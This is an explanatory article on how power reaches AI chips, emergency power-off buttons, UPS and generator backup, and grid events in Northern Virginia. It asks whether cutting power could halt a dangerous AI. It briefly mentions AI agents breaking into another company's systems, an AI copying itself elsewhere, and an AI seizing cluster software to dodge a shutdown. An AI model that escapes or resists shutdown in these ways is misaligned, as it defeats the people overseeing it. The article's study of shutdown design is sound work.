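# Emergency power-off and backup power in AI data centres, and why cutting the power does not stop AI at once

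## How electricity reaches an AI chip, and where it can be stopped

A chip without power computes nothing, so a common answer to worries about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is that people can always cut the electricity to the computers running it. Hall's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research institute RAND, on how easy this might be at a single site: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer considers it almost impossible on a global scale.

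Most replies to the claim that we could just pull the plug on an AI concern people and software. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue, and that a capable enough system would copy itself elsewhere before anyone saw a problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* adds that strong AI systems run across many machines, so there is no single plug. But suppose the system runs on known hardware in one building, and the people in charge want it off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks disconnection from the grid as the last of six escalating responses to an AI that has escaped control. The first reason it gives for disconnection failing is that backup power keeps the building running.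 Where, then, would someone have to cut the power, and how long afterwards would the chips stop?

### From the transmission line to the chip

The most capable AI models run on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips at once, in data centres, which are buildings that house computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. The largest data centres need more power than the local grid can supply. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts traditional data centres at under 30 megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts (kW), and a small electric heater draws about one kilowatt. According to the paper, AI sites above 100 MW should connect directly to the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry power across a region.

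The current flows from the line into a substation, a yard of breakers and transformers, where the transformers lower the voltage. A transformer passes power between two coils of wire and changes its voltage on the way. The intermediate levels differ from site to site. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) starts its account at 13.8 kilovolts, while the example circuit in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) starts at 35 kilovolts. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) traces the rest of the path in most detail. The transformer that feeds the building typically delivers 480 volts in the United States and 400 in Europe and Asia.

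The electricity next reaches the switchgear, a row of metal cabinets with the breakers that join, separate and protect circuits. A circuit breaker is a switch that opens by itself when too much current flows, and people can also open it on purpose. The transfer switch normally connects the load to the grid. When the grid supply fails, the switch connects the load to the standby generators instead, without anyone having to order the change. These generators are engines that usually burn diesel and start automatically. *Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers* (2026) compares four computer models, and in all of them the transfer follows from what the next device in the chain senses on its input.

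That device is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which powers the computers from a battery, or in some designs a flywheel, the moment the normal supply fails. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the battery type as having three parts: a converter from alternating to direct current, the battery, and a converter back to alternating current. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the double-conversion UPS, through which the computers draw their power all the time, as the dominant kind at large data centres. When the grid fails, the battery feeds the second converter, so power to the computers is not interrupted.

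Power distribution units then split the current among rows of racks, which are cabinets of servers. Racks draw more power than they used to, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 190 to 230 kW for a single rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin NVL72 system. Inside the rack, several power supply units working in parallel convert the alternating current to direct current at about 48 volts, on a conductor that all the servers share. If the design includes a rack battery, it connects to the same conductor. Small converters on the server boards then lower the voltage to roughly one volt for the processor.

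### What a cut leaves running

Disconnecting the power at one point in a data centre affects only what lies downstream, on the side towards the chips. Any energy source downstream of that point, such as a backup battery, keeps supplying power.

*EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) simulates a 100 MW site where computers use 80% of the power and motors use 20%. When a disturbance hits the grid, the UPS stops drawing any power from it and runs the servers on battery. The motors have no battery, so they stop. A grid failure can therefore stop the machinery around the computers before it stops the computers, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell the difference. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026) reports that utilities can see the total power at the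 connection point but generally can't see the batteries and generators behind it. A utility could therefore measure zero power at that point while every chip is still computing.

The table applies the rule to a site with all the usual equipment. Real sites lack some of these power sources, which changes the answer.

| Where the supply opens | What can still feed the chips |
|---|---|
| Utility's breaker at the grid connection | On-site power plant, standby generators, UPS batteries, rack batteries, capacitors |
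| Input of the UPS | UPS batteries, rack batteries, capacitors |
| Output of the UPS, or a distribution unit | Rack batteries, capacitors |
| Between the rack battery and the servers | Small capacitors on the server boards |

Capacitors store a little charge and release it very fast. Those inside a power supply unit keep its output steady for some milliseconds after its input is lost, which is too short to matter to anyone trying to stop a computer. Engineers call this interval the hold-up time. An on-site power plant can keep the computers running for much longer. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, calls such plant "behind-the-meter". NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) defines the term as generation that shares its grid connection with a load. Opening that connection leaves the plant and the computers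 connected to each other, so the plant can still power the computers if it can run without the grid.

Cutting the power closer to the chips means opening more switches. The grid connection may have one breaker or a handful. A central UPS typically handles 2 to 5 MW, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, so the 80 MW of computers in the simulated site would need at least 16 to 40 of them, each with its own output to open. If all 80 MW went to Vera Rubin racks, there would be about 350 to 420 of them. Racks can also have parallel power paths. Vermeer's single cable, pulled from one power supply unit, may have no effect in a rack whose other units can carry the load, and where two separate feeds serve the same rack, both have to be opened. An emergency power-off (EPO) control, the subject of the next section, opens a whole room's breakers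 in one action, including those on the output of the backup supply.

The best place to cut the power is also changing. Lee and colleagues report that batteries in individual racks can replace the central UPS and may save about 10% of the energy used in power delivery, which gives operators a reason to adopt them. In that design, opening every breaker in the electrical room still leaves a charged battery in every rack. However, because 48 volts is too low for racks that draw a megawatt, the large data-centre companies are turning to direct current at around 800 volts, with the power supplies and batteries in a separate cabinet beside the servers. A breaker on the cable between the two cabinets would be downstream of those batteries, so opening it would stop the chips almost at once. Whether a given site could be stopped quickly may therefore depend on where its batteries and breakers are.

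### How long stored energy lasts

How long a source carries on after a cut is a matter of division:

running time = stored energy ÷ power drawn

Engineers usually measure energy in kilowatt-hours (kWh), where one kilowatt-hour is one kilowatt sustained for an hour. How long a battery lasts depends on the load as well as the energy stored. A battery holding 1 kWh can power a 15 kW load for one fifteenth of an hour, or four minutes. It would power a Vera Rubin rack for only 16 to 19 seconds, if it could deliver that much power at all.

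When several energy stores lie downstream of a cut and take over from one another, their energies add up. Suppose the 15 kW rack has its own 1 kWh battery, and its share of the room's UPS battery is 1.25 kWh, enough for five more minutes. With equally fast switches, the rack runs for nine minutes after a cut above the UPS, four minutes after a cut between the UPS and the rack, and a tiny fraction of a second after a cut below the rack battery.

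In practice, energy losses and changes in the load both affect how long a battery lasts. Mughees and colleagues put the loss in a UPS, which turns to heat, at 2–4%, and even 4% would shorten four minutes by only about ten seconds. Changes in the load matter far more. Chips in a large training run alternate between computing and exchanging results, nearly in unison, and Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. These swings normally average out over a few seconds. But if the work stops and the chips stay on, the power stays low, and a battery sized for four minutes at full load can keep idle machines powered for roughly twenty.

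A generator's stored energy is the fuel in its tank, and each delivery adds to it. A gas-fired plant on a pipeline has no fixed store, so its run time has no set limit. It can power the computers until someone shuts it down, closes the gas valve or opens a breaker between the plant and the computers.

### What counts as stopped, and how long it takes

"Off" can mean that the chips have stopped computing, that the equipment no longer carries any voltage, or that nobody and nothing can start it again. Equipment can easily be off in one sense but not another. An operator can end a job by command and leave every rack powered, so an electrician would still treat the racks as live. Mughees and colleagues put the idle draw of a training cluster at 20–25% of its full load. A UPS battery also remains charged, and dangerous to a fire crew, after its output breaker has opened and the servers have lost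 power. For someone worried about what an AI system is doing, the first concern is whether the chips have stopped computing.

Stopping a training run may not require cutting power to the whole site. The chips in synchronous training wait for one another, so losing a few racks can stall the entire job until software restarts it on the remaining racks. But operators generally run many copies of a model that is answering users, and the others keep working when one loses power.

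Halt time is the time from the decision to stop until the chips stop computing. It is made up of the time it takes to reach the right person or switch, the time the switch takes to act, and the time the stored energy downstream takes to run out. It doesn't include making the decision or keeping the power off afterwards, but a plan needs to cover both.

Deciding can easily take longer than the rest of the process. After agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its procedures. According to Axios, an automated monitor now alerts staff, who must pause the suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even this fast rule, with the decision largely made in advance, allows half an hour. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who also spoke to Hall, pointed out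 that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

Then someone has to find the switch, or the person with access to it. Colgan and colleagues analyse a case in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model and runs it in a colocation data centre, a building whose owner rents out space and power to many customers. The original developer has no control over the hardware. The utility can disconnect the building from the grid but cannot open the breakers inside. That leaves the building's operator, who they say may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. If the operator refused, getting a court order would take more time. The American and British proposals discussed later deal with who should have the power to give such an order.

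Breakers cut power quickly. During a grid fault in July 2024 that NERC investigated, protective equipment on a 230-kilovolt line detected and cleared six short circuits in 42 to 66 milliseconds each. Breakers inside a building work on a similar scale. Nearly all of the electrical delay therefore comes from stored energy and generation. Power to the chip lasts a few milliseconds if the cut is downstream of every battery, minutes if a battery is still connected, and hours or longer if a generator is.

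After the power is cut, it must also be kept off, because much of this equipment is designed to restore supply automatically. In the simulated 100 MW site, the UPS starts drawing from the grid again, at a preset rate, as soon as the voltage recovers. NERC found that some real installations do the same, while others stay on backup until a person switches them over by hand. Servers can also start up on their own when power returns, if their owners have set them to. Solid-state drives keep their data without electricity, so the model survives the power cut, along with any checkpoint, a saved copy of a training run's state from which the work can resume. The power stays off only as long as someone keeps the breakers open, for instance by padlocking each one and having a guard withhold the keys.

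## The emergency power-off button in a computer room

The EPO control for a computer room is usually a large red push-button on the wall near the exit. It is meant to protect people from fire and electric shock. Whether a data centre has one depends on wiring rules and on how much the owner fears an accidental shutdown, not on what the computers are running.

### A rule that began with a fire

In 1959 a fire broke out in a Pentagon computer room that belonged to an Air Force statistical agency. The room had no sprinklers, and the fire, fed by magnetic tape, burned for more than five hours. Richard Schlosser, a data-centre designer, later traced the emergency power-off button to this fire through library research. According to TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010), he found that Congress had asked the National Fire Protection Association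 (NFPA), a US standards body, for rules to protect data centres, and that the new rules included a kill switch. That article quotes a damage figure of $30 million, while TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* puts it at over $6 million.

Firefighters still want the button because spraying water into a room full of live equipment can give them a shock, and an electrical fault can keep feeding a fire for as long as current flows. In some buildings the button is connected to the fire alarm panel, which can cut the power automatically before the sprinklers start.

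Article 645 of NFPA's National Electrical Code contains the requirement for the button. The current edition is from 2026, but the code has legal force only where a state or city adopts it. Adoption can take years, so older editions still apply in many places. For Article 645 the difference is small. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Summary of Significant 2026 NEC® Changes* (2026), prepared for the committee reviewing the new edition, lists no change to the article. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a building official who posts as jar546 warns colleagues not to assume that the new edition is stricter about the button. It moves the main conditions from section 645.4 to section 645.5 without changing their substance. According to the drafting records in NFPA (2024), the panel revised these conditions, and the main exception to them, to correct section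 references.

### The bargain in Article 645

Computer rooms often have a raised floor, with cold air flowing to the racks through the space underneath. Cables in that space are a fire risk because the fans push smoke from burning insulation into the room. The code's general rules therefore strictly limit what electricians can install there. They forbid flexible metal conduit with a plastic coating, for example, and require installers to fasten cables down.

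Article 645 offers easier rules to owners who want them. As EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* sets out, flexible conduit that feeds computers can lie loose under the floor, and the choice of communications cable is wider. In return, the room has to meet six conditions:

- It has a means of disconnecting the power that complies with section 645.10.
- Its cooling system serves only the computers, or else has dampers that close off the room's ducts in a fire.
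- All the computing and communications equipment is of a type that a testing body has approved.
- Only the people who run and maintain the equipment have access.
- Fire-resistant walls, floors and ceilings separate it from the rest of the building.
- It contains no electrical equipment that has nothing to do with running the room.

The first condition, in Section 645.10, is the reason for the button on the wall. It requires a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room and a similar one for the room's dedicated cooling. The cooling disconnect must also close the dampers. Stopping the fans gives the fire less fresh air and slows the spread of smoke. Under an earlier draft of the new edition (NFPA, 2024), the owner can use a single control for both or place two labelled controls together.

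The section also lets an owner divide the room into zones and disconnect each one separately. This makes sense for a fire in one corner, but someone trying to stop a computation could press the button for one zone and leave the others running.

A separate standard, NFPA 75, covers gas systems that put out fires without water. The 2013 edition, which EC&M quotes, requires that all electronic equipment lose power when the gas is released. Owners can avoid this too if a risk analysis shows that they need continuous power. They have to weigh the harm from an interruption, for instance at a hospital or an emergency call centre, against the chance of losing the equipment to the fire.

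### From the button to the breakers

The breakers in a data centre can carry thousands of amperes, far more than a push-button could interrupt. The emergency power-off button therefore switches a small control circuit, which opens the breakers.

1. Someone lifts the cover and presses the button, which changes the state of the control circuit.
2. A control relay responds. This is a small switch that an electric current operates, and it passes the signal from one button to many devices at once.
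3. Each breaker on the UPS output receives the signal in its shunt trip, a coil that releases the breaker's latch. Springs then pull the contacts apart. Some designs have a contactor here instead, which is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed, and which opens when the magnet loses its current.
4. The UPS receives the same signal at its own EPO input, a pair of terminals on the cabinet, and its electronics stop supplying power.
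5. The battery breaker opens and separates the battery from the rest of the UPS.

Steps 3 to 5 happen at the same time, so together they take less time than the sum of their individual times. Section 645.10 sets no time limit. The figures below are typical for this kind of equipment, and a given site would have to run its own tests to find its actual figures.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Lifting the cover and pressing the button | 1 to 2 seconds |
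| Control relay | 10 to 20 milliseconds |
| Shunt trip and breaker on the UPS output | 30 to 60 milliseconds |
| Contactor, where there is one instead | 20 to 50 milliseconds |
| The UPS's response to its EPO input | A few milliseconds to some tens of milliseconds |
| Battery breaker | 30 to 60 milliseconds |

All the breakers open less than a tenth of a second after someone presses the button. Capacitors in the power supplies keep the servers running for a few milliseconds more. Even someone standing next to the button takes far longer to press it than the equipment takes to cut the power.

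A shunt trip and a contactor behave differently when the control circuit fails. A shunt trip needs current to work, so if a wire breaks or the control supply fails, the button stops working, and nobody may notice until they need it. A contactor opens when it loses its control supply, which shuts down the room. An owner who mainly worries about unplanned outages has a reason to prefer the shunt trip, although it is less reliable in an emergency.

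### Why the UPS does not step in

An EPO system has to cut every path that power can take through or around the UPS. The diagrams in the Tri-Service Electrical Working Group's *TSEWG TP-19* (2017) show breakers on the supply to the converter, the output, the battery and the static bypass. The static bypass is an electronic switch that connects the computers directly to the incoming supply if the UPS fails.

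If an EPO circuit only switched off the converter that feeds the computers, the UPS might detect this as a failure and switch to the static bypass, which would keep the room running. Many sites also have a maintenance bypass, a route outside the cabinet that lets technicians work on the UPS without interrupting the load. The working group considers an arrangement with five breakers in the feeds and the bypass panel the best for keeping the load powered, but such features also add breakers that the designer of an EPO circuit must account for.

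The US military's current purchasing specification, the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Static Uninterruptible Power Supply (UPS)* (2025), calls for a covered red button, separate from the UPS, that opens the battery, input, output and bypass breakers. It also requires the UPS to carry the load on its battery whenever the incoming supply fails, so a grid failure leaves the battery connected to the computers, whereas pressing the button disconnects it.

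Standby generators can't restore power to the room after someone presses the button. They don't start, because the grid supply is still present, and if they were already running, the open breakers would block their power. However, the button may not disconnect energy storage beyond those breakers, such as a rack battery, which could keep some equipment running.

A tripped breaker also stays open until someone resets it, so the equipment does not restart automatically as it often does after a grid failure. Recovering from an EPO usually means sending people to the electrical room to close the breakers by hand. This manual reset is one of the button's main drawbacks for an owner, but a major advantage if the goal is to keep the computers off.

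### When the UPS is in another room

Section 645.11 requires the button to disconnect a UPS inside the computer room and to disconnect the battery from its load. It exempts sources of 750 volt-amperes or less, about enough for one modest server, and installations under Article 685, which covers industrial systems that need an orderly shutdown.

Large UPS units usually stand in a separate electrical room, where the rule does not apply to them. In *Data center*, an electrician who posts as bnewport asked other electricians about a site with two computer rooms and three UPS units. The first room drew on units 1 and 2, and the second on units 2 and 3. The customer wanted a button that would cut power to the second room without affecting the first. But shutting down both of the second room's units would leave the first room with only unit 1 and no spare.

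Another member replied that the usual solution is to put shunt trips on the breakers between the UPS units and the room. The button opens those breakers, which cuts power to the computers but leaves the UPS units on. This is lawful because section 645.10 covers power to the equipment in the room, which the button cuts.

bnewport feared that a fire crew would switch off the building's main supply and believe everything inside was dead while the UPS and its battery were still live. A live UPS endangers the crew, but once the breaker in front of it is open, the computers halt just as fast as if the UPS were off. The example also shows that one button stops only a room, or a zone within one, while the room next door keeps running. Stopping an AI model that runs in eight halls could therefore take eight presses, unless the owner has linked the buttons to a single control.

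### Data centres without a button

An owner can lawfully omit the button in two ways. The first is an exception in Article 645 for what the code calls critical operations data systems. According to EC&M, these are systems that need to run continuously for reasons of "public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity". Almost any commercial data centre could claim business continuity, but the local authority that enforces the code has to agree.

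The exception came out of a campaign by members of two industry groups, AFCOM and the Uptime Institute, who began talking in 2007 to the NFPA panels that write the code. Large companies had already tried to use their influence to change the rule and failed. The new group looked into why the rule existed and offered the fire services something in exchange for giving up the button. Schlosser told TechTarget that firefighters considered it a "big deal" to give up that control. The change appeared in the 2011 edition, which also allowed owners who kept an EPO to move it from the exit doors to a place agreed with the local authority, such as a locked room.

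To use the exception, the owner must have an approved procedure for removing power and stopping the air flow, and qualified staff available at all times to show emergency crews how to do it. The room also needs smoke detection, a suitable fire suppression system and approved types of cable under the floor. The exception removes only the remote control, so someone must still be able to open the breakers.

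The other way to avoid the button is to follow the code's ordinary wiring rules throughout, instead of the easier ones in Article 645. The article then doesn't apply, and neither does its requirement for a button. One of the replies to bnewport recommends this to any customer who cares about reliability. The owner loses some flexibility. According to another reply, moving equipment without flexible cords could mean paying an electrician double time at four on a Sunday morning. An owner who brings power in from overhead and leaves the underfloor space empty loses very little.

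Many people in the trade don't know that the article is optional. jar546 admits to wrongly enforcing the button requirement for years, and says no designer ever replied that their wiring already met the ordinary rules. bnewport, who had worked in many data centres, estimated that 99% had a button and had assumed that all of them needed one. The estimate is one electrician's impression from an old discussion, and it is an unreliable guide to the AI data centres being built now, because their owners have specialist designers and a lot to lose if someone presses the button by mistake.

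Article 646 covers factory-built data centres, which arrive in a container or similar enclosure. The drafts of the 2026 edition require them to have an approved means of disconnecting all their electronic equipment, whichever wiring rules the builder follows.

Data centres with no button can differ a lot in how quickly anyone could stop them. One that relies on the critical operations exception must have a written procedure for cutting the power and someone available at all times who knows it. Article 645 doesn't require either from a data centre that has opted out. Its staff may well have a procedure anyway, but a government official who wanted the site stopped couldn't count on it.

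### Pressed by mistake

Ken Brill, the founder of the Uptime Institute, called an unwanted EPO "a corporate heart attack". A common cause is a visitor mistaking the button for a door release, which is easy to do because the rules require the button to be next to the exit.

The EPO cut the power twice at Trinity Information Services, a healthcare company in Michigan. The first time was on Easter Sunday 2003, when the company was bringing clinical applications online in a newly opened data centre. Tom Roberts, who managed the site, then persuaded the local fire marshal to let him put the system in bypass, so that a button would do nothing unless his staff enabled it. However, the building's plans contained an error, and Roberts didn't know that a loop of wiring ran around the bypass. In 2008 the EPO cut the power again.

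Trinity's loop went unnoticed for about five years, probably because a full test of an EPO system shuts down the room. The opposite kind of wiring error, one that stopped the button from working, could stay hidden for just as long. A button that staff have disabled with a bypass may also look the same as one that works.

The best-documented case occurred in New York on 29 August 2021. At 8:25 that evening, power from the utility, Con Edison, dipped. Bloomberg's *NYC Subway Failed Because Someone Pushed the Wrong Button* reports that the interruption lasted only milliseconds. Some mechanical equipment at the subway's Rail Control Center stopped soon afterwards, but the computers kept running. At 9:06, according to Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*, everything connected to one of the centre's power distribution units lost power. Half of the subway system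 stopped running.

Two engineering firms, HDR and WSP, investigated for the state. WSP concluded from the equipment's logs and the manufacturer's assessment that someone had most likely pressed the unit's EPO button, which had no protective cover. *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)* (Donelan, 2021) passed these findings on to other network engineers. The building's computers had kept running through a grid disturbance, but within 41 minutes the apparent button press shut many of them down.

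The shutdown itself would have taken a fraction of a second, but restoring power took more than an hour, according to FOX 5 NY's *'Human error' blamed for massive subway power outage*. The investigators blamed the delay on how the transit authority organised its maintenance. NBC New York reports that dozens of trains and hundreds of people were stranded, with a large rescue in the Bronx. Mass Transit says the incident lasted two hours and 50 minutes and Bloomberg says five hours, perhaps because one counts the incident at the control centre and the other the disruption to trains. News 12's *Massive subway outage caused by human error, not power outage, report finds* (2021) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a review of all the authority's control centres.

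Some unwanted presses are deliberate. In April 2007 a disgruntled technician pressed the button at the data centre that controls California's electrical grid, and the FBI treated it as sabotage. *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* (Miller, 2007) reports that officials believed the incident could have disrupted power across the western United States if it had happened during business hours instead of late on a Sunday.

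The simplest guard is a hinged plastic cover, preferably with an alarm that sounds when someone lifts it. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a server room with a covered button at each exit, and tells people to press one if there is danger and no staff member is nearby. The code permits further measures against accidental use. Some designs require two separate actions, such as pressing two buttons or turning and then pushing. Others sound an alarm for several seconds before cutting the power, so that staff can cancel. A key switch can disable the system during maintenance, and putting the button in a locked room keeps it away from visitors.

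Most of these guards add only seconds to the halt time. The locked room and the key switch can add much more, because someone may first have to find whoever has the key. They are also the only guards here that would have hindered the technician in California, though they do little against an employee who is entitled to the key.

### Stopping at once or in order

Designers of factory machinery have long had to choose between stopping a machine fast and stopping it gently. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into categories. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes the two most relevant here. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately and lets the machine come to rest on its own. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the controls bring the machine to rest, and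 then cuts the power. The US machinery standard, NFPA 79, uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

Cutting the power sooner is not always safer, because a heavy spinning part may coast for a long time without power, while a motor that still has power can brake it. *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops but not category 2, in which the machine stops but keeps its power.

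These rules are for machines and do not bind a server room, but pressing an EPO button can be compared to a category 0 stop. The computers lose power mid-task, a training run loses all its work since the last checkpoint, and open files may be damaged. Ending the jobs, saving their state and then removing the power corresponds to category 1. Ending the jobs but leaving the racks on is closest to category 2.

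Unlike a flywheel, a chip does not coast when its power is suddenly cut, so the orderly stop is there to protect the owner's work. It also depends on the cluster's own software carrying out the command, which may not happen if an AI system has got control of that software. Machine builders have a partial answer in the category 1 stop, which wenglor describes as one with a time-delayed disconnection. A simple timer can provide the delay. A data centre could likewise give the software, say, two minutes to save its work and then open the breakers whether or not it has finished. The timer would have to be separate from the computers it was switching off.

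European practice distinguishes between two functions that the American button tends to merge: an emergency stop, which halts dangerous movement, and emergency switching off, which removes electricity that is itself the danger. An EPO button is for emergency switching off. Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, notes that the EU's Machinery Directive uses only the term "emergency stop". The detailed European rules on stopping therefore apply to machines, while computer rooms come under national wiring rules. Those rules generally require emergency switching wherever there is a danger to remove, and they don't relax the requirements for underfloor cables in exchange for a button, so more depends on the designer and the local fire service. The results vary, and a data centre in Strasbourg that burned in 2021 had no general cut-off.

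## Northern Virginia, 2024 to 2026: data centres that kept running without the grid

An EPO control opens the circuit between the backup supply and the computers. A transmission line fault occurs on the grid side of the backup supply, so it affects the computers far less. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, a line fault in Northern Virginia led dozens of data centres to leave the grid and run on their own batteries and generators. These events are a fair guide to what would happen if a utility disconnected data centres on purpose.

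Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world. Dominion Energy, the local utility, owns the power lines. PJM Interconnection operates the wider grid, which covers 13 states and the District of Columbia.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Many short circuits on overhead lines clear by themselves, as when a branch touches a wire and falls away, so utilities set the breakers to open, wait briefly and close again. This time, each closing reconnected the short circuit, and the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal until the breakers reopened. NERC recorded six of these dips.

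| Dip | Start (seconds) | Length (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

The voltage was low for about a third of a second in total. In that time the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres. The data centres' own controls disconnected this load, not the utility's equipment. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts losses at about 60 separate connection points across 25 to 30 substations, ranging from 2 to 85 MW each.

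The designers intended the data centres to leave the grid briefly during voltage dips like these. Operators told NERC that their designs follow the ITIC curve, a computer-industry chart of how low the supply voltage can go, and for how long, before equipment may fail. The curve allows a complete loss of voltage for only about 20 milliseconds. All six dips were deeper and longer than the curve allows, so each UPS had to take over.

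A battery UPS would normally have returned its load to the grid as soon as each dip ended. When NERC asked the owners why so much load had stayed off the grid, it learned of another control that counts dips and can work with either a central UPS or rack batteries. If the control counts a set number of dips within a set time, typically three in one minute, it transfers the site to backup power and keeps it there until a person switches it back. Owners have some reason to want this, because a grid that dips three times in a minute may be about to fail altogether, and cooling equipment tolerates repeated interruptions poorly.

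At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid and did not return for hours. UPS batteries generally last for minutes, so the sites that kept running through those hours must have been on their generators.

### The events of 2025 and 2026

The second event came on 17 February 2025, when a high-voltage line malfunctioned and about 40 data centres switched to backup power at once, according to *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026). The centres had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes. PJM puts the drop in grid demand at about 1,500 MW, but Mark Lauby, NERC's chief engineer, puts it at 1,800 MW in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* (2025). *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025) also gives 1,800 MW, and blames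 "unknown and uncoordinated" protection inside the facilities.

The third was the largest load transfer in PJM's history. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a wire pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line next to a substation. Dominion suspects that badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's record alongside Dominion's preliminary findings, which include this timeline.

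| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line opens, recloses at once and opens again |
| 07:56:15 | Dominion receives abnormal-voltage alarms |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end of the line recloses and opens again |
| 07:56:33 | First loss of load: 2,970 MW |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end recloses once more, then opens and stays open |
| 07:57:40 | Second loss of load: 1,099 MW |
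| 07:57:40 to 07:58:14 | Three capacitor banks disconnect, which lowers the voltage |
| 07:59:05 to 07:59:55 | Two reactors connect, which lowers it further |

The reclosing attempts came at almost the same intervals as in 2024, about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault. The first wave of data centres disconnected just after the third and fourth dips, as expected if many of them still had controls that disconnect a site after three dips. PJM has so far said only that the likely cause is the way the sites respond to low voltage. The loss of the first data centres raised the grid's voltage, and the high voltage caused a second wave to disconnect.

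The figures and timings don't match exactly. The two waves total 4,069 MW, while demand fell by 3,869 MW in Dominion's zone and by 3,779 MW across the whole of PJM. Some sites may have reconnected before others disconnected, and other customers' demand changes constantly. PJM's demand reached its lowest point at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion logged the second wave. By any of these figures, more than a fifth of the demand in Dominion's zone disappeared in about a minute and a half.

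The data centres moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes. That was much faster than in 2024, perhaps because their staff had learned from the earlier events.

It is harder to establish whether every computer kept running, because PJM and Dominion measured the power flowing through their own equipment, not what the servers were doing. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in the POWER Magazine commentary *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that during a transfer the UPS switches to battery, the generators receive a start signal, and the site keeps computing "without dropping a transaction". He is describing equipment that works as it should, and offers no logs from the sites involved. The quick return of the load supports him to some extent, because data halls that had lost power would probably have taken longer to recover. A few of the thousands of devices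 switching at once may well have failed, but most of the computers very likely kept running.

### From battery to engine

When the grid fails, batteries can take over instantly but soon run down, so they power the site until the diesel engines, which can run for days, have started. The times below are typical and vary by site.

While the UPS battery powers the computers, the site's controls usually wait a few seconds before starting the engines, because most voltage dips end well before then. If the voltage has not recovered, the controls start the engines, which heaters keep warm so that they can reach full speed in about ten seconds. On a large site, dozens of generators must then synchronise, so that their voltages rise and fall in step, before they can share the load. This can extend the whole process to between 30 seconds and a minute.

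The transfer switch then moves the site to the generators. Each UPS gradually draws more power from them, over perhaps ten seconds or more, because an engine slows down if it has to take its full load at once. The battery supplies the rest until then and afterwards starts to recharge.

The cooling often has no battery, so it has to restart on generator power, and large chillers can take several minutes to return to full output. Racks of AI chips give off so much heat that some sites put the pumps on a UPS or keep a tank of chilled water. Without cooling, the chips slow down and then switch themselves off to avoid damage. If the generators failed to restart the cooling, heat could stop the computers before the batteries ran out.

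A rotary UPS does the same job with a spinning mass. A flywheel and a generator turn together, and a clutch can connect them to a diesel engine. Grid power normally keeps the flywheel turning. When the grid fails, the flywheel's momentum drives the generator while the engine starts, and the clutch engages before the flywheel has slowed too far. The flywheel typically stores enough energy for about ten seconds, which leaves little time for a second attempt if the engine doesn't start. According to NERC, a rotary UPS also responds to a brief dip differently from a battery UPS, because it starts the engine straight away and staff usually have to transfer the load back to the grid by hand.

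Once the generators are carrying the load, fuel limits how long the site can run. Tanks commonly hold enough for a day or two at full load, and owners sign contracts for priority deliveries to refill them before they run out. Sites often have more generators than they need, so staff can shut one down for an oil change or a repair while the others keep running.

### The energy a 100 MW site needs

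At the 100 MW site from the first section, the UPS supports the computers, which draw 80 MW, and only the generators support the cooling and other motors, which draw 20 MW. Suppose the generators take over after one minute, the batteries can carry the computers for five minutes, and the tanks hold enough fuel for 48 hours. These are plausible values, not measurements from the Virginia sites.

To bridge the first minute, the batteries have to supply

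80 MW × 1/60 hour ≈ 1.3 megawatt-hours (MWh).

Fully charged, they hold

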